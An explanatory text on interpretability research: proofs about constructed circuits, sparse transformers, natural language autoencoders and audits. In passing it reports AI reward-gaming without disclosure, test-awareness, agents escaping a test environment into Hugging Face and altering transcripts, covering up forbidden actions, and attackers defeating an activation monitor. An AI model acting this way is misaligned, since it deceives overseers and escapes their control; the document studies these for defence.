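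Pruning had selected two attention heads for the quote task, 7.11 and 9.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. Somani replaced each head's attention pattern with a short program that computes where the head attends, using the symbols and their positions. Somani kept the heads' other matrices, which determine what information each head moves. A given prompt now fixes the attention pattern, so the solver no longer has to multiply unknown quantities together.

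Somani then retrained the whole model to restore its performance. The model eventually gave the right answer on every prompt, but it did not need the installed programs, since removing both program heads changed none of its decisions.

The model's behavior before this retraining explained much of the problem. With the original heads 7.11 and 9.0 removed, it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts (98 percent) correctly. It therefore already had a backup route for those prompts, and retraining extended that route to the remaining 24. Removing the whole selected circuit left 710 correct answers, not far above the 640 expected from guessing.

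Somani therefore froze every parameter outside the program heads and trained only the matrices inside them. If someone removes the program heads, everything that this training changed disappears with them. The result is exactly the model that existed before the training with its program heads removed:

trained model without the program heads = untrained model without the program heads.

Because this equation holds for every input, the training cannot have created a new route around the programs, though the old backup route remains.

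A final round of pruning dropped head 9.0, which had turned out to be unnecessary. The remaining circuit has three edges:

embedding → first MLP → program head 7.11 → output scores.

It satisfied all four properties on all 1,280 prompts. Removing any one edge produced wrong answers on all 640 prompts for one type of quotation mark. The complete check took 67 seconds, whereas an earlier encoding needed about eight minutes just to set up one prompt.

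The robustness proof is short because the last step of the model is linear. Let m be the margin between the scores for the right and wrong quotation marks, and let u and v be the vectors that produce those two scores from the final stream. Changing each coordinate by up to ε can reduce the margin by at most

ε × (|u_1 − v_1| + |u_2 − v_2| + …).

The decision is safe exactly when m is larger than ε times the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if m is 3 and the absolute differences add up to 150, the decision is safe for any ε below 0.02. In Somani's circuit, the smallest limit on ε for any prompt was 0.0151, above the required 0.01.

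### Training networks with few connections

Somani built a single circuit into an already trained model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained whole transformers so that their circuits would be simpler from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

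Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict Python code, then tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers each, such as which quotation mark closes a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a set level of performance when all other activations were replaced with their averages. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction loss.

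The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is as small as one neuron or one coordinate of the residual stream. One neuron in the first MLP detects a quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal. Somani's three-edge circuit has the same general structure, so the two kinds of model may solve the task similarly.

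Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The D4 network uses a similar method, but it compares its average with the start marker's share, and both shrink at the same rate as the text gets longer. The Python model in effect uses a fixed threshold. If the threshold were 0.15, for instance, two open brackets among 10 symbols would pass it (an average of 0.2), but two among 100 would not (0.02).

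Gao and colleagues used this to predict errors. As expected, the full model failed to close long nested lists correctly, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment made it close a flat list as though it were nested. Dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. The circuit predicted failures outside the examples used to find it, which is strong evidence that it captures something real.

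The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in training and in use, partly because current chips are designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. Enlarging a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both ability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues could not preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is still difficult.

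Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. As a partial solution, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between them. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. These results are preliminary and cover only two tasks.

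*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) later tested sparse models at an even finer scale, removing one weight at a time and having a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. The rules were reliable on new text for 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights still have no short description. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) instead limits the number of active MLP neurons. It also reports compact circuits, and finds that moderately wider layers could offset the loss in performance.

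### Small circuits can still be wrong

Circuits in sparse models are easier to read, but they need the same tests as other circuits. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori repeated the work using simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on most tasks, but the pruning method could also produce circuits for things the model does not do.

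In one test, the circuit had to predict "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's, a rule that makes no sense in the stories. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The sensible task, predicting "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning had in effect built a new behavior from the model's parts by switching off the right combination of other nodes.

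In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of those sentences, so it could not have relied on that shortcut.

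Drori points out that these results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training itself. He mostly replaced activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with averages did but may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues had also acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing. A reply to Drori's post recommends switching off random or adversarially chosen sets of nodes, so that a circuit cannot depend on one convenient combination. Hadad and colleagues pursue a similar aim by proof with their patching certificate, though so far only in small image networks.

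A solver can also show that a description of a sparse circuit is wrong. Somani looked for short programs that matched a quote circuit and a bracket-counting circuit derived from the work of Gao and colleagues, using a small ReLU network in place of each circuit to make the comparison easier. Both programs agreed with all the examples used to choose them, and the solver proved the bracket program correct throughout a bounded domain.

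For the quote program, the solver found a counterexample with three symbols:

[!, ", !]

The program produced a double quotation mark, but the circuit and its stand-in produced a single one. The program's answer looks more sensible, since the input contains a double mark, but the program was meant to describe the circuit. The counterexample rules out the kind of program Somani tried, though a more complicated one might work.

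### Discovery or construction

A proof about a discovered circuit applies to the network only if someone can bound the difference between the two, and nobody can yet do this for a large transformer. The argument for construction is that when the description is a working part of the network, there is no difference to bound for that part. The rest of the network can stay as it was, so most of its abilities should survive. In Somani's case, installing and training the program heads raised perplexity from 24.7 to 25.6.

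*The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues for using solvers on selected parts of a language model, for example to prove that a pathway cannot bypass a guard unless a certain condition holds. Such proofs would not require verifying the whole model.

Sparse training is a milder form of construction, since the developer restricts the network's connections but doesn't choose its algorithm. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the need to train for interpretability is a downside that the team accepts to get clean circuits. Somani suggests combining sparse training with the search for exact circuits, which may be easier to find in a sparse model.

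One objection is that the proof is about a modified model rather than the original. Somani does not claim that the original heads followed the programs or that the original model contains a three-edge circuit. This matters little to a developer who can replace the original with the modified model, provided the modified model still works well. Somani measured only how well it predicts text, so its performance on other tasks is unknown. A proof about a modified copy is of little use to an auditor who has to assess somebody else's model.

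The domain is also just a list of 1,280 prompts, so the proof guarantees nothing about other prompts. The solver found a failure on a three-symbol input outside the list. The regions in the image experiments contain infinitely many inputs, but each input is close to one of a few chosen images.

This limitation applies to the quote circuit, but not necessarily to every constructed network. The bracket network is a worked example, though nobody has published it as an experiment. Suppose we removed its secondary head and replaced its main head with one that gives every position exactly the same weight and reads only the symbol there. The 74 combinations of length and depth from the earlier proof sketch would then cover every D4 beginning with four open brackets, up to length 150. Checking the rebuilt network on one string for each combination, with exact arithmetic, would prove the safety property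 for about 10^35 strings. This works because the domain has a simple structure, which ordinary text lacks.

The most serious objection for safety is that the guarantee covers only the circuit, not the rest of the model. Somani's proof applies to the circuit with all other parts of the model set to zero. The full model also answered all 1,280 prompts correctly, but this doesn't prove that it has the four properties. The test also compared only two symbols, so the full model might score a third symbol higher than either.

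The backup route also makes it harder to prevent a behavior. If someone removed both program heads to stop the model from closing quotes, it would still prefer the correct mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. If the behavior were dangerous, the developer would also have to prove that the rest of the model, which is still an ordinary neural network, could not produce it.

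## Summaries in words, and what can be claimed about large models

Somani's proof covers one small circuit on 1,280 prompts. Researchers have no such proofs for frontier models, the most capable current language models, and usually describe what they find inside them in ordinary sentences. An *algorithmic summary* states the method a network uses, in words or a formula, without describing the parts that carry it out. The bracket network's counting rule, put into words, is an example.

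### Adding by rotation

The best-studied summary describes small networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out that a one-layer transformer trained on this task had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles.

With p = 7, each step around the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. To add 5 and 4:

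1. The number 5 becomes the angle A = 257.1°, and 4 becomes B = 205.7°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. The identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22. A similar identity gives a sine of 0.97. Together they belong to the angle 102.9°, which is two steps from zero.
3. Each possible answer c, with angle C, receives the score cos(A + B − C).

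| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 |

The winner is 2, the remainder when 9 is divided by 7.

A larger prime needs more than one circle. With p = 59, the answers next to the right one score 0.994, almost as high as the right one. The networks therefore use several *frequencies*. At frequency k, moving from one number to the next takes k steps around the circle. At frequency 24, the neighbors of the right answer score only −0.83. Frequency 24 has its own near misses, 27 places from the right answer, but they score −0.96 at frequency 1. When the network adds up the scores, each circle helps rule out the others' near misses.

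### The clock and the pizza

"It adds the angles" leaves open how the network combines them. The identity in step 2 multiplies one number's cosine by the other's, and attention can multiply activations. But if a head always gives both numbers the same weight, it can only average them. The average of two points on a circle is the midpoint of the line between them:

(cos A + cos B)/2 = cos((A − B)/2) × cos((A + B)/2),

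and likewise for the sines. The midpoint lies on a line through the center at the angle (A + B)/2, so an MLP can recover A + B by doubling that angle. The integral that Yip and colleagues found in an MLP does exactly this, with half the sum going in and the whole sum coming out.

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues, also in 2023, named the multiplying method the clock and the averaging method the pizza, and reported finding both in trained networks. In their idealized form, the two methods score an answer as follows:

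- Clock: cos(A + B − C)
- Pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

Both put the right answer first. But the pizza's extra factor shrinks toward zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the center. With p = 7 and a single frequency, the margins between the right answer and the runner-up are:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
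| 5 + 4 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 5 + 1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Suppose a proof relies on a description whose scores may be off by 0.1, so the margin must exceed 0.2. The proof works for both sums if the description is a clock, but fails for 5 + 1 if it is a pizza. Someone who knows only that the network adds angles can't tell which case applies.

Later work has questioned how large the difference is. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that networks trained on this task all use the same, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and combining the frequencies leaves one. In a follow-up, McCracken and co-authors dispute that equal and learned attention lead to different circuits. If they are right, the more abstract summary is better because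 it covers more networks. But it describes the scores less directly, so anyone who needs a margin still has to examine the weights.

### What the words leave out

A summary in words usually omits which parts of the network do the computation, which inputs the method applies to, and what the exceptions are. These omissions can mislead in a large model, but they do little harm in modular addition with p = 59, because a computer can run the network on all 3,481 input pairs.

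For example, consider the neuron that promotes "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) includes machine-written descriptions of every neuron in that Llama model. Shone and Dunlap point out that the description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

Two parts of a model can also share a description but affect its output differently. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the color of grass and found two features that both fired on the word "green", had similar example texts and promoted similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other left it unchanged, because that feature feeds later features about color codes. When the researchers asked for the code for green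 instead, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five look-alike features and had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which one would affect the answer. The model scored 0.457 from example texts alone, on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to. Ten groups are a small sample, but the result suggests that it is hard to tell from text labels what a part causes.

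### Turning activations into text

Researchers use summaries in words on frontier models anyway, because no other kind of description can be both produced at that scale and read by people. Language models now write many of these summaries.

Some tools produce single words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey improved one such tool, the Jacobian lens, by discarding groups of activations that had added noise to its averages. Other tools produce whole sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open questions about another model's activations, using example activations paired with questions and answers. The answers are hard to get because researchers must already know what the example activations contain.

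A *natural language autoencoder* needs no such answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build it from two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a text z about it. The *reconstructor* sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for the second copy: nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so there is no direct way to check the text, but one can check whether the vector comes back. Training reduces the average squared error,

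L = average of ‖h − reconstruction from z‖²,

and the researchers report quality as the *fraction of variance explained*,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

Unmodified copies write nonsense, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that produced each activation, which gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to good reconstructions, and the finished versions reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

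### How far to trust a readout

Nothing in the training objective requires the text to be true, or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To test for one, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to use mostly the ordinary meaning of the texts.

They also tested whether the texts are connected to what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it", and the readout at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They edited the text to mention a mouse instead, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the second line ended in "mouse" or "house", but only about half the time.

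In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the readout and adding the resulting difference made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not contain the words the model then produced.

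The verbalizer's main known error is confabulation. It produces false claims about the input at a substantial rate, and the rate does not fall with training. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Broad themes are right more often than details, and a claim that recurs at several neighboring words is more likely to be true. But the researchers could check these patterns only for claims about the input, which can be compared with the text. Claims about the model's internal state have no known right answer to compare them with.

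Fraser-Taliente and colleagues handle this with indirect tests. To measure whether a model suspects that it is being tested, they take readouts at 50 random points in a transcript and count the transcript if any readout refers to a test. The count was higher on real evaluations than on ordinary use, and it fell when they made the test prompts more realistic. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. These comparisons support the measure as an average over many transcripts, but they are much weaker evidence about any one sentence in a readout.

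*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that one cannot trace which part of an activation led to which part of the text, and that the verbalizer may output the thoughts an auditor is looking for even when they are absent from the activation. The first objection is more serious for safety. An FVE of 0.7 means that the text misses 30 percent of the variance, and nobody knows what that part contains. In the bracket network, a readout could explain 99 percent of the variance over all strings and still lose the tiny difference between three and four open brackets in a long string.

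### Audits with planted faults

One way to test whether such tools are useful is to hide something in a model and see whether an auditor finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their readouts to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more effectively than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that caused it.

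Shone and Dunlap tried the same kind of exercise with neurons, which need no extra training or labels. They compared each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. The retrained models had three kinds of planted behavior:

- backdoors
- *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more widely
- *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem unrelated to it

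An auditor used neurons to help find the hidden behaviors from the weights. This is easier than most real audits because the auditor has the original model for comparison and can concentrate on what changed.

Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons with other tools on simpler tasks. For detecting harmful text, neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering a model's behavior, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

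Their most useful result for safety is about *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. On a benchmark of hazardous cybersecurity questions, most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing only the model's answers would have missed this, because the answers get worse either way.

### Two laboratories change course

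The goal of *full reverse engineering* is a complete account of a network's computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) suggests this account could be as explicit as pseudocode. Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from this goal.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of approach in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team is led by Nanda, whose work on modular addition had been an example of what full reverse engineering could achieve. The team says it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Most existing methods work poorly on large models that act over many steps and write long chains of reasoning. Replacement networks still have sizable errors, and when researchers disable one part of a model, other parts often take over. The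 team now uses *proxy tasks*, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for problems expected later.

The team cited sparse autoencoders as its cautionary example. It spent much of 2024 reducing their reconstruction error without learning whether they were useful. When it switched to practical tasks, it found them good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

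The team's favorite success involved very little understanding. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios built to tempt it, but wrote that it suspected a test in over 80 percent of them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on pairs of prompts, such as one presenting a scenario as fictional and one presenting it as real, and used it to steer the model away from this suspicion. Steering with some of these directions raised misbehavior to 8 or 9 percent, while random directions had no such effect. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda concludes that near-complete understanding contributed nothing to this result.

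Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later, shifting toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that reading what models write may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve harder problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. It has also proved difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider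 them reliable enough to be the main defense.

### The case for continuing

Neither team claims that full reverse engineering is impossible. Nanda and colleagues call it one bet among several and cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time.

Several arguments support continuing to make that bet. Cammarata thinks the outlook is much better than the field had feared, because researchers can study neurons directly and use AI agents to run experiments at a scale people could not. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts points out that people designed and built neural networks, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. One critic in the comments on the DeepMind post argues that the most important discoveries seldom come with a plan for their use. Newton could hardly have said in advance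 what mechanics would be good for. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps.

The dispute is partly about reconstruction error. Nanda and colleagues want to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, and ask what a lower but nonzero error means. That is a fair question when the goal is to find faults, but for a proof it has an exact answer, because the error must fit within the margin on every input. A field that stops measuring this error will make less progress toward proofs, even if it gets better at audits. But current errors in large models are so far from what a proof needs that small improvements do not yet help.

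### Finding a fault and ruling one out

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readouts suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Those examples are evidence independent of the verbalizer, so the finding is reliable however often the verbalizer confabulates.

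The absence of a finding has no such support. Suppose an auditor reads a model's activations and sees no sign of deception. To conclude that the model never deceives anyone, the auditor would need three further premises:

1. The text reports everything relevant in the activation.
2. The auditor read every place where deception might appear.
3. The inputs included every situation that could trigger it.

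In the work on Claude, the readouts miss 20 to 40 percent of the variance, cover one layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and sample 50 points in a transcript. The third premise fails for any finite set of prompts. A sound over-approximation would need none of the three premises, but nobody has a useful one for a frontier model, or an exact definition of deception to check it against.

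The reply is that few safety decisions rest on a proof. A nuclear power plant has several barriers between the fuel and the environment, and engineers do not claim that any one of them is perfect. Henry reports that Nanda makes the same case for interpretability. A method that misses many problems still adds protection if it catches some that the other methods miss.

That proviso matters because a second monitor adds less when it misses the same incidents as the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of serious incidents. Together they miss 1 percent if their misses are independent, 5 percent if the second misses half of what gets past the first, and 10 percent if they miss the same incidents. Two monitors that both read a model's written reasoning are likely to share many failures. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging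 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators relied mainly on the agents' written records, and found that the agents had altered parts of about 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts. Activations are a more independent source of evidence because reading them does not depend on what the agents wrote.

The comparison with other fields is weaker in two respects. First, training can change a model so that a monitor no longer works, whereas a crack in a steel vessel does not change in response to inspection. Henry cites research in which attackers reduced an activation monitor's detection rate to zero, although they needed access to the monitor or control over training. Second, engineers have long records of how often their inspections fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many AI monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

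Planted faults are the closest thing AI auditors have to such a record, because someone knows what the faults are and can count how many the auditors miss. The resulting rates apply only to faults like the planted ones and to auditors who know there is something to look for.
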